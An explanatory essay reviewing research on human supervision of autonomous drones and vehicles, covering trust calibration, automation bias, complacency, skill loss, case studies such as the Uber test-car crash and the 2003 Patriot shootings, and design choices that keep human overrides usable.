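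Supervisors' experience is much less useful for telling a fairly good drone from an excellent one. A drone that fails once in 500 flights is about six times as likely to complete 100 flights without a failure as one that fails once in 50, so a clean record gives a supervisor good grounds for ruling out the worse drone. But a drone that fails once in 5,000 flights is only 1.2 times as likely to have a clean record as one that fails once in 500. After 100 flights, most supervisors of the two better drones will have seen no failures and will probably trust them equally, although one fails ten times as often as the other.

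Supervisors of the same drone can also reach different conclusions. Suppose 50 people each supervise 100 flights of the drone that fails once in 500. They can expect about ten failures in total, and about nine of them will see at least one while the other 41 see none. In the worked model of gaining and losing trust, each of the 41 would end with trust above 0.99, while a supervisor whose only failure came on the last flight would have trust of about 0.7. Neither figure is a good measure of the drone's reliability. Someone would have to pool all 50 records to estimate the true failure rate.

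The calculation also assumes that a supervisor notices every failure. She will almost certainly notice a drone hitting a wall, but she has to check the pictures to learn that its software overlooked a crack. If the software overlooks a crack on one flight in 50, and she checks the pictures from one flight in ten, chosen at random, she will catch an error on an average of one flight in 500. She therefore has an 82% chance of finding none in 100 flights. Errors will seem to her a tenth as frequent as they are. If finding none persuades her to check only one flight in 20, the software will seem even more reliable.

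Trust can therefore keep rising after a supervisor has stopped collecting evidence for it. Cummings and Mitchell found signs of automation bias (following a machine's advice or action despite available evidence against it) among operators who supervised four armed drones by veto. Rebensky and colleagues also found the most uncorrected labels under veto. Neither experiment followed people for long enough to show whether less checking led to more trust, so that link is plausible but these experiments did not test it.

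Trust doesn't always rise with experience. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues studied 22 teams that each flew a simulated drone through ten missions of up to 40 minutes, spread over two sessions one or two weeks apart. One participant planned the route and another took the photographs. The pilot was a trained experimenter posing as an artificial agent, who exchanged typed messages with them using a restricted vocabulary. Participants answered 25 questions about trust after each session, and their average trust in the agent fell from 4.09 to 3.54 on a five-point scale.

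McNeese and colleagues describe the fall as significant, but the overall test of the difference between sessions has a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also say in one place that 1 on the rating scale means strong agreement, and in another that it means strong disagreement. They interpret a lower score as less trust, which is the more plausible reading given what the participants had just been through.

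The experimenters introduced failures during the missions. Sometimes the shared display broke down, and sometimes the agent misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team needed. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the agent fly the drone towards forbidden enemy territory while denying that it was going there. Only 41% of the teams overcame the attack. Participants answered the second set of trust questions soon afterwards, so their answers may reflect that one event more than their experience over all six missions.

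The result contradicts the claim that people trust autonomous systems more simply because they get used to them. It doesn't contradict the narrower claim that people come to trust a system that keeps working, because the agent in this experiment did not keep working. Scores for trust in the whole team also fell, from 3.24 to 2.35, so participants may have become less happy with the exercise in general as well as with the agent.

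Nam and colleagues also found that trust fell with use, this time without staged failures. Participants answered questions about trust before the experiment and again after each five-minute trial, and their scores were lower afterwards in all three conditions. The fall was smallest when participants shared control with the software. Nam and colleagues attribute the fall to the robots' behaviour, which was hard to control and understand. But the first questionnaire asked about autonomous systems in general, while the later ones asked about these robots. Participants may have trusted these robots, which got stuck in dead ends, less than autonomous systems in general, without having lost any trust in the robots themselves.

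Evidence from real flights supports the claim more strongly, because the trust curves Wang and colleagues reconstructed rose slowly during cruise. Together with the results on models of trust over time, this suggests that trust usually rises while a system performs well and the user can see that it does.

### Who gives a machine more autonomy, and why

If people grant autonomy to machines they trust, a supervisor should take decisions back when her trust is low and hand them over when it is high. The shared condition in Nam and colleagues' experiment partly tests this, because participants could change who was steering.

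After ten seconds of poor results, the system recommended a switch and then started a ten-second countdown. If the participant did nothing, the system made the switch itself, but the participant could then reverse it, so this was a veto arrangement. Trust averaged 1.9 when participants switched before the countdown ended and 4.0 when they left the switch to the system.

Poor results alone can't explain this gap, since warnings came before both kinds of switch. People with lower trust seem to have been less willing to wait. But participants almost never switched without a recommendation, so low trust by itself rarely prompted them to act. The averages also combine switches in both directions, so a participant who granted autonomy by handing the steering to the software and one who took it back both count as switching at low trust. Participants who switched more often did not trust the robots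 less overall.

Nam and colleagues also looked at smaller interventions, such as a short correction to the flock's direction. In the shared condition, trust averaged 3.4 when participants made these corrections and 4.0 at other times. In the manual condition, the gap was about a third of a point on a 20-point scale. The statistical tests make these small gaps look more certain than they are, because they treated more than a million moments from just 20 people as separate observations.

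Trust isn't the only reason for handing over a decision. Rebensky and colleagues cite Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004), who found that people usually rely more on automation they trust, but that a heavy workload can make them use it even when their trust is low. A supervisor who receives a request for approval every ten seconds may ask her employer to let the drones act unless she vetoes a decision, because she can't keep up. If she later takes back fewer decisions, her workload may also be the reason.

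Performance can also affect both trust and autonomy. A drone that flies well will earn more trust, and it will need fewer interventions regardless of how much people trust it. This complicates McNeese and colleagues' comparison of teams. On one question about the agent, the lowest-performing teams showed less trust than the middle group (3.31 against 4.35). McNeese and colleagues say at one point that low trust causes poor performance, but they acknowledge elsewhere that poor performance could equally have caused the low trust. The best teams scored 3.79 on the same question, below the middle group, so trust didn't rise steadily with performance.

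For individuals, trust and taking back decisions probably affect each other. Low trust makes people quicker to take back decisions from the machine, and being able to do so may make them trust it more. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to change people's trust without changing the machine, for example by showing some of them a recording of a rare failure, and then let them choose how much autonomy to allow.

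None of these experiments shows how organisations decide how much autonomy to give a machine. An employer can increase it to reduce staffing, and a regulator can approve the change based on test results, without asking whether the people who work with the machine trust it. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX didn't know that MCAS existed, so their trust in it can't have influenced the decision to use it. Pilots' acceptance mattered more with Auto GCAS, because a pilot who distrusted the system could turn it off.

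Surveys of pilots offer some indirect evidence about adoption. In *Collegiate Pilots' Willingness to Pilot an Aircraft in UAS Integrated Airspace*, Ozyurek (2026) asked 52 student pilots at a flight school in Michigan to imagine flying a small Cessna in clear weather with drones in the area. People on the ground piloted the drones in one scenario, and the drones were autonomous in the other. The students rated statements such as "I would feel safe piloting an aircraft in this situation". Their willingness to fly did not differ significantly between the scenarios (p = 0.33).

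Ozyurek calls the result inconclusive. The sample was small, all the students came from one school, and everyone read the scenario with human pilots first. In both scenarios, the drones stayed in airspace separate from crewed aircraft, so the students had little reason to care who was flying them. Ozyurek suggests that young pilots may have grown up accepting automation, but labels this as speculation. The survey measured whether students would fly near drones whose autonomy somebody else had chosen, not whether they trusted the drones or how much autonomy they would allow them.

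Ryan (2026), in *Study Finds Collegiate Pilots Neutral on UAS Autonomy*, contrasts Ozyurek's result with a larger 2022 survey of 380 US pilots by Vempati, Woods and Winter. The survey covered highly automated passenger aircraft, such as air taxis, flying in the same airspace as the pilots. Professional pilots were more willing to fly near these aircraft when the aircraft had a human pilot on board than when someone monitored them remotely.

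According to Ozyurek, the pilots' written comments in the 2022 survey were more favourable to greater drone autonomy, largely because they doubted that remote pilots had the training and experience to fly in shared airspace. Some pilots may therefore prefer an onboard pilot to software, and software to a remote pilot, which would mean they care more about who has control, and from where, than about how much control humans have.

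Autonomy could also seem to increase trust where it doesn't, because companies may give more autonomy to the drones their supervisors already trust. Suppose a company uses two models of inspection drone, both under consent, and its supervisors give the better model a trust score of 85 out of 100 and the other a score of 60. The company therefore moves the better model to veto, and its score drops to 80 because the supervisors dislike losing the right to approve each approach. A researcher who visits a year later will find that the drones under veto score 20 points higher than those under consent, even though the move to veto lowered their score by five.

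## Why supervisors fail to override when they should

When a company moves its inspection drones from consent to veto, its supervisors stop making the routine decisions and are left with the ones the software gets wrong. Those decisions tend to be harder, they arrive without warning, and the supervisors no longer get regular practice. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in chemical plants and other process industries, and much of the later research builds on it.

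She argues that designers who see operators as unreliable automate as much of the job as they can and leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks usually include noticing that the automation has failed and taking over from it.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots in one direction and then the other. Someone who has watched an automated plant for years may control it like a beginner. She will also usually have to take over when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than average.

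An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who suddenly takes over from a computer has no time for that.

Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. And if the owners installed a computer because it makes faster and better decisions than the operator, she can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

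Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. When an engine lost power on a China Airlines flight in 1985, the autopilot held the aircraft steady by lowering one wing, which hid the problem from the crew. When they switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled and dived. A drone with a damaged propeller could fly level until its other motors had no power to spare.

Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies, not an experiment, and it covers several different ways to fail. Later researchers gave them separate names:

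| Cause | What goes wrong | Example with an inspection drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complacency | The supervisor checks the machine less often than its error rate warrants | She doesn't look at the drone's video while it drifts towards a wall |
| Automation bias | She follows the machine against other available evidence | She can see glass in the video but accepts the software's report of open air |
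| Loss of situation awareness | She doesn't know what the machine is doing or what will happen next | She looks at the video but can't tell which wall the drone is facing |
| Loss of manual skill | She knows what to do but does it badly | She takes over and steers the drone into the balcony |

### Complacency

In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people did two jobs by hand in a flight simulation while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The software's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants caught about 82% of the software's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant.

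Participants caught nearly all the failures when watching the engine was their only task, so they could recognise a failure. But when they had other work to do and the machine behaved consistently, they checked the gauges too rarely.

A missed failure doesn't prove someone was complacent, though. A supervisor with four drones can't watch them all at once, so she will miss some errors even if she divides her attention as well as possible. To show complacency, a researcher has to know how often she should have checked, which depends on how often the machine fails and how much harm a failure does.

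### Automation bias

The best evidence for automation bias comes from experiments in which people have the correct information in front of them. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes flight simulations in which people with a very good but imperfect automated aid made more mistakes. They missed problems that the aid didn't point out, and they followed the aid even when their training suggested that the aircraft might be at risk.

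In one of these experiments (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), participants with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to announce, while participants without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. The missed events could also be due to complacency, since the participants may not have looked at the gauges. Acting on a wrong instruction is clearer evidence of bias. In another study, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

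In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how automation bias varies with people's knowledge of AI. About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with the help of a decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the aid. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, participants' confidence and how the researchers described the aid also affected the results.

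The experiment is unusually large, but its participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, not trained air-defence crews. Horowitz and Kahn also couldn't randomly assign how much participants knew about AI, so those who knew a little may differ from the others in another way that explains the result.

### Loss of situation awareness

A supervisor can watch the right screen and still not understand what is happening. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), participants made decisions about a car journey with different amounts of help from software, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to make their next decision. They knew the basic facts about as well as participants who had worked by hand, but understood their meaning less well.

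Driving studies have found a similar delay. In a simulator experiment reported in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers either drove by hand or supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed. When a hazard appeared, the supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than the manual drivers and had less time left before a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard became urgent.

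*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* points out that regaining awareness takes time, and a sudden failure may not leave enough. Even if the supervisor notices the problem at once, this delay adds to the time needed to understand it, which makes the time condition for an effective override harder to meet.

Partial automation doesn't affect every driver's attention in the same way. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies, but not all, found that drivers glanced away from the road markedly more often. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

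### Loss of manual skill

Skill loss has the least direct evidence of these causes, because an experiment would have to keep people from practising for months or years. Casner and colleagues (2014) instead tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation turned off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge had predicted that both kinds of skill would fade.

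The study compared pilots at one point in time, so it can't show how well each of them flew before years of using automation. They had also all learned to fly by hand first. Bainbridge warned that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. This may matter more for drone supervisors, many of whom will never have worked as manual drone pilots.

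People can also drive worse immediately after using automation. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues) describes simulator studies in which drivers who had just taken over responded late and swerved more sharply, and longer periods of automation seemed to make this worse. Half an hour is too short to forget how to drive, so these effects more likely come from lost awareness or the need to readjust to the controls.

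### How a better machine can give a worse result

All four causes reduce the share of a machine's errors that people correct. If that share falls far enough, more errors can go uncorrected even when the machine makes fewer of them.

Suppose the software on the inspection drones decides which approaches to a wall are safe, and 8% of its decisions are wrong. (The figures are illustrative.) The supervisor checks carefully and catches 80% of the errors, leaving 1.6% of all decisions wrong. Her employer then installs software that is wrong only 2% of the time. Errors are now so rare that she hardly checks and catches only 10% of them, leaving 1.8% of all decisions wrong.

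errors that get through = error rate × (1 − share caught)

| Error rate | Share caught | Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 80% | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 2% | 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 2% | 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2% | 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 2% | 10% | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| 1% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The new software makes a quarter as many errors as the old, so more errors get through only if the share the supervisor misses rises from 20% to over 80%. If she caught half of the new software's errors, fewer would get through than before.

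The reversal is also impossible if the new software makes few enough errors. With the old software, 1.6% of decisions were wrong and uncorrected, so any software with an error rate below 1.6% will do better even if nobody checks it. The reversal is therefore most likely when people were catching nearly all of the old software's errors and the new software is only moderately better.

The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so it may hide a real loss. If most of the old software's errors only wasted time on harmless shadows, while most of the new software's remaining errors involve glass, 10 errors could do more damage than 16. But supervisors also sometimes override correct decisions, and a supervisor who intervenes less will make fewer of those mistakes.

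She could also catch a smaller share of errors for reasons unrelated to trust. For example, her employer might notice that the better software leaves her with spare time and give her eight drones instead of four.

### The evidence on degrees of automation

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for this kind of trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of one function, such as analysing information, or also took on a later one, such as choosing the action. They ranked the conditions in each experiment, then correlated the degree of automation with each result. A negative correlation means the result tended to fall as automation increased.

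| Result | Average correlation | Number of experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after it broke down and the person took over | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload that participants reported | −0.24 | 12 |

More automation tended to improve performance in routine operation and worsen it after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. The correlation between automation and workload was not quite statistically significant, and the one between automation and situation awareness was only just significant.

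The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In these, the correlation was +0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, which suggests that people cope better with failures if they have been choosing the actions themselves. But the −0.90 is much less certain than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both came from a research group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. One of the six, Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four armed drones, found no effect on situation awareness.

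The meta-analysis doesn't show when a better machine gives a worse result overall. It measured how well people did the whole job by hand after a complete breakdown, not how many single errors they caught while the machine was running, and it didn't account for how often breakdowns happen. Suppose more automation saves a company $50 on each normal flight but adds $100,000 to the cost of each failure because the supervisor recovers less well (these figures are also illustrative). The company saves money overall if the system fails less than about once in 2,000 flights. People living behind the balconies might reasonably object to deciding this way.

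Researchers also disagree about how far the findings apply outside the laboratory. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and the individual results were inconsistent, a concern that David Kaber raised about such studies in general. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should study complex systems directly and base design principles on the results. When they later studied licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator, they didn't find the expected trade-offs.

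Wickens (2017) defends the model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying some parts and elaborating others would answer some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens co-wrote the meta-analysis. Both sides may be right about the settings they studied, because licensed operators have training, colleagues and procedures that students in a laboratory lack. A new drone supervisor working alone in a van may be more like the students.

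### Drivers who watched and still crashed

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment at Volvo that tested whether people would intervene if they kept their eyes on the road. Volvo employees supervised a car that drove itself very reliably around a test track behind another vehicle. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish in the lane. For 76 of the drivers, the test car neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of them (28%) hit the object.

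The researchers had tried to prevent this. They told the drivers that they had to supervise the car and could steer or brake at any time. Most of the 76 also had a training session on the system's limits, including that it could not handle objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away too often or for too long got a reminder.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail. The cars were travelling at up to 70 kilometres per hour. The drivers could see the object briefly from the top of a rise, and several seconds later it came back into view about three seconds, or 60 metres, ahead. All but one had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

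Looking away at the critical moment therefore doesn't explain the crashes. Hand position doesn't explain them either, because 9 of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the other 46 (26%). None of the drivers who crashed braked, and only about half started to steer. Almost all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions the experiment as an example of automation bias, but the term fits only partly because the car gave no wrong advice. The drivers had to infer from its silence that it would deal with the object. Victor and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between what drivers expected and what the car could do. Complacency may also have contributed, since 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road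 earlier in the drive.

The drivers' own trust ratings seem to confirm that excessive trust was to blame. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the object, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. Across all drivers, including those who crashed, the typical high-trust driver started to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. But among drivers who avoided the object, the two groups started to steer at similar times.

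But the researchers asked drivers about trust after the event, when they knew how it had ended. A driver who had just hit a bag while waiting for the car to brake had a reason to report having trusted it. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association, not proof that trust caused the crashes. High trust also didn't always lead to a crash, since 25 drivers who reported it steered around the object in time.

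The experiment also had no group that drove by hand, so it can't show how many of the 21 would have hit the object without automation. Some might have, although few attentive drivers would drive into a stationary car that they had three seconds to avoid.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Before concluding that too much trust kept someone from overriding a machine, an accident investigator should establish whether the person had an override, enough time to use it, and the right information. Too much trust is easy to assume after an accident because there is no control group to compare the person with.

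During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Horowitz and colleagues write that people had the final decision to fire in both cases. They report that US Army investigators considered automation bias a factor and found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews.

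The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado reported that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar stations. The crew checked for the coded radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They believed a missile was coming at them, and they fired.

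The crew could have overridden the system by holding their fire. They had about a minute to decide, which was enough time to refuse but left little time to find other evidence. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The criteria for identifying a missile were also too broad, and the crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

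A crew with well-calibrated trust might have fired too. The computer reported a missile, the identification check seemed to agree, and the crew could have died if they waited. The strongest reason for doubt was that real attacks were rare. A US Defense Science Board task force (2005) counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the main campaign and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries engaged. With so many friendly flights, even a small rate of misidentification would produce many false alarms for each real missile.

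The task force also found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. Excessive trust therefore probably contributed, but it came partly from that training. Its effect also can't be separated from that of the missing information, because a crew with a full picture of the airspace could have checked the computer's report against it.

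### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, near Phoenix, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* describes her as distracted by a television programme on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last few seconds:

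| Time | The car's software | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 seconds before impact | Drove at about 44 miles per hour | Looked down |
| 5.6 seconds before | Detected Herzberg, then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle | Was still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds before | Recognised the danger, but held back its response for a second in case of a false alarm | Looked up about a second before impact |
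| 0.2 seconds before | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds before | Was still slowing the car | Turned the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | | Braked |

The operator could steer or brake at any moment, so she had a working override. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. But if she had been watching the road and had seen Herzberg as soon as the software detected her, she would have had 4.2 seconds to start braking. That figure comes from the time formula, using a speed of 44 miles per hour, or about 20 metres per second, and hard braking of 7 metres per second squared. Because it was dark, she might not have seen Herzberg that early, but the Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

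She also had access to the most important information, the view through the windscreen. The software gave her no information until it was too late. It had been tracking an object in the road for more than four seconds, but each time it reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier movements and so failed to predict that Herzberg would cross the car's path.

This is a stronger case for complacency than the Patriot shooting, because the operator had time and could have seen the information she needed by looking. She spent about a third of the trip looking down. That shows how much she relied on the car, though nobody measured her trust, and boredom could also have made her look away. She was on her second lap of a fixed test route, and the software had been driving for 19 minutes, which is within Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a quiet display.

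The Safety Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, and in 17 of them the car didn't hit the pedestrian.

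## Design choices that keep an override usable, and what they cost

A supervisor who checks too rarely will miss the machine's errors, but if she intervenes more often, she will also reverse more of its good decisions. Overriding is worthwhile only if the benefit of her corrections outweighs the harm from her own mistakes and the time she spends.

### When overriding does more good than harm

Suppose the inspection drones make 1,000 decisions about approaching walls, and 2% of them are wrong. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) The supervisor corrects half of the 20 errors, but she also wrongly reverses 5% of the 980 good decisions. She has removed 10 errors and added 49. Her overrides therefore do net harm unless an uncorrected machine error costs more than 4.9 times as much as a wrong reversal. In general:

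break-even cost ratio = (share of good decisions × share of them reversed) / (share of bad decisions × share of them corrected)

| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Good decisions reversed | Break-even cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 50% | 5% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 4.9 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5% | 19.9 |
| 2% | 100% | 5% | 2.5 |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 1.0 |

Overriding a machine becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. In the main example, good decisions outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so wrong reversals matter a great deal. Reducing the share of good decisions the supervisor reverses from 5% to 1% would cut the ratio of wrong to correct reversals by four-fifths, while catching every error would cut it only by half.

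Near an occupied balcony, the actual cost ratio is probably far above 4.9, because a collision could injure someone, while a cancelled approach usually means losing one photograph. The harm from a wrong reversal also depends on how she overrides the drone. Ordering a hover wastes a few seconds, but taking manual control close to a wall could cause the collision she was trying to prevent. Designers can therefore reduce this harm by making the least harmful override the easiest to use.

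Approving every decision also takes up her time. If the four drones make 120 decisions an hour and she needs 20 seconds to judge each one, she spends 40 minutes of every hour on approvals. That is 67% of her time, just under Cummings and Mitchell's 70% threshold. If requests came every ten seconds, she would need two hours to judge an hour's worth.

She could save most of this time if the software could identify its doubtful decisions. Suppose it flags 10% of its decisions, and these contain 80% of the errors. Out of 1,000 decisions, she now judges 100, of which 16 are wrong. At the same rates as before, she corrects eight errors and wrongly reverses about four good decisions, in a tenth of the time. If she also judged the other 900, she would correct two more errors and reverse 45 more good decisions.

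### Showing the drone's reasons and confidence

To judge a drone's decisions, the supervisor needs to know what it has detected and how it is responding. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested how much of this to put on the screen. Each of 78 online workers watched one of five 90-second recordings of simulated search missions, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. When a drone changed its behaviour, the display showed the reason, for example that it was flying lower and slower because it had detected mist.

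When two drones changed their behaviour at about the same time, 64% of the online workers understood both changes if the explanations were short, compared with 48% if they were detailed. With about 16 people per recording, that is a difference of only two or three people. But comments from both groups also suggested overload. One of the experienced participants had time to read about only one drone.

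Explanations didn't protect people from the drones' mistakes. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it, and five of the seven experienced participants believed the drone. Online workers answered 23% of questions about the situation correctly for that recording, compared with 62.5% when a single drone was right. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their experiment can't show this because nobody watched the recordings without explanations. It also measured understanding rather than overrides, since participants couldn't control the drones.

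Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's display saved space by giving details only when a drone's confidence was low. This is the same kind of sorting as in the worked example, and it fails when a drone is confident but wrong. In one recording, a drone reported nonexistent mist with high confidence, so the display left out details that might have helped viewers notice the mistake. An inspection drone that mistakes glass for open air may be just as confident. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend letting people check explanations, and their detailed version showed the relevant video frames beside the text.

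Checking takes time, however. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes a US Air Force Research Laboratory experiment in which people took longer to plan drones' routes when the task was highly automated, because they spent time verifying the software's imperfect suggestions.

Some later systems offer advice as well as explanations. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) proposes software that advises the operator of several drones and uses a small set of human demonstrations to improve its estimates. The paper also notes that the developers of an earlier system, which let operators talk to a drone team through a language model, had not tested it on people.

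### Requests to take over

A machine can also alert the supervisor when she needs to intervene. In another of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's recordings, a drone with a mechanical fault displayed a blinking controller icon and a request for manual control. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the fault and said they would have taken over.

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Othman (2026) tested requests of this kind on 33 people. Participants watched videos of a self-driving ground vehicle with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. The vehicle stopped wherever a truck or a pile of logs might block its path. In one condition, it then asked the participant to take over or let it continue. In the other, it decided on its own and the participant could not intervene.

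With requests, participants felt more responsible for the outcome (an average of 3.85 on a seven-point scale, up from 2.94) but rated the system as less reliable (4.7 out of 7, down from 5.1). Their mental workload did not change significantly. These results cover only what people felt, and can't show whether requests led to better overrides, because the other condition had no overrides for comparison.

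The path was clear in every case that Andersson and Othman analysed, so every override was unnecessary. Participants still took over 7.6% of the time when the vehicle's camera and the drone's earlier photograph both showed a clear path, and 31.8% of the time when the photograph showed an obstacle. Taking over was a reasonable precaution when the images conflicted, and it carried no penalty in the experiment. But if a supervisor wrongly reversed 7.6% of good decisions in the worked example, the break-even ratio would rise from 4.9 to 7.4.

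Several participants didn't know how old the photograph was. Andersson and Othman therefore recommend displaying the time difference between the two views, which adds almost nothing to the workload.

A request also has to arrive early enough to leave time for an effective override. The ground vehicle could stop and wait for an answer, and a multi-rotor drone can often hover while it waits, though this uses some battery. But a machine can only request help with a problem it has detected. A supervisor who gets used to prompt requests could assume that all is well when none arrives, as many drivers in Volvo's experiment did.

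### Handing work back and forth

Returning some of the work to the supervisor can keep her checking the machine even when it doesn't signal that it needs help. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people flew a simulated aircraft while software monitored its engines. Midway through, some participants took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. After the software resumed the task, these participants detected significantly more of its errors than those who had never done it by hand.

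This is better evidence than a change in reported trust, because noticing an error is the first step in a correct override. The person has to do ten minutes of extra work, and may do the job worse than the software during that time. Because the supervisor has four drones to watch, they should do this work when little else is happening.

Some systems instead change the level of automation according to how well the person is performing. In one experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, software took over more of an image-analysis task when a participant's performance fell and gave work back when it improved. Participants performed better on this task when the level changed than when it stayed fixed, and they preferred it that way. But high automation also raised their scores, so the software rarely gave work back. The researchers then made it easier for the level to go down than up, and participants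 spent more time at lower levels.

Performance may not be the right trigger. In a later test with 24 people, the level changed with performance for one group and on a timetable for the other, and the groups' performance did not differ significantly. The test could have missed a small difference, but changing the level may also have helped in itself by keeping people alert. If so, a timetable would be simpler, and the supervisor could prepare for each change.

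Frequent changes in the level of automation can also make the supervisor lose track of what the software is doing. Even fixed levels can cause this when they differ between tasks. In two of the Air Force experiments, participants assigned jobs to drones and then planned the drones' routes. They performed better when both tasks had similar levels of automation, and those with mixed levels sometimes acted on a false belief about what the software would do. A supervisor who thinks a drone needs consent to act, when it will actually proceed unless vetoed, may wait for a request while the drone flies in.

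People can also set the level of automation themselves. When participants did so, they were slightly better at a separate task of spotting changes than when the software set it, but slightly slower at analysing images, because choosing a level is extra work. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose a veto arrangement, while less extraverted ones tended to choose consent. An employer should therefore be wary of letting each supervisor decide which actions need her approval, because that should depend on the danger rather than on her personality.

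Under shared control, either the person or the software can propose a switch. Participants in Nam and colleagues' robot-swarm experiment almost never switched without a recommendation, so the person's right to propose a switch may add little in practice.

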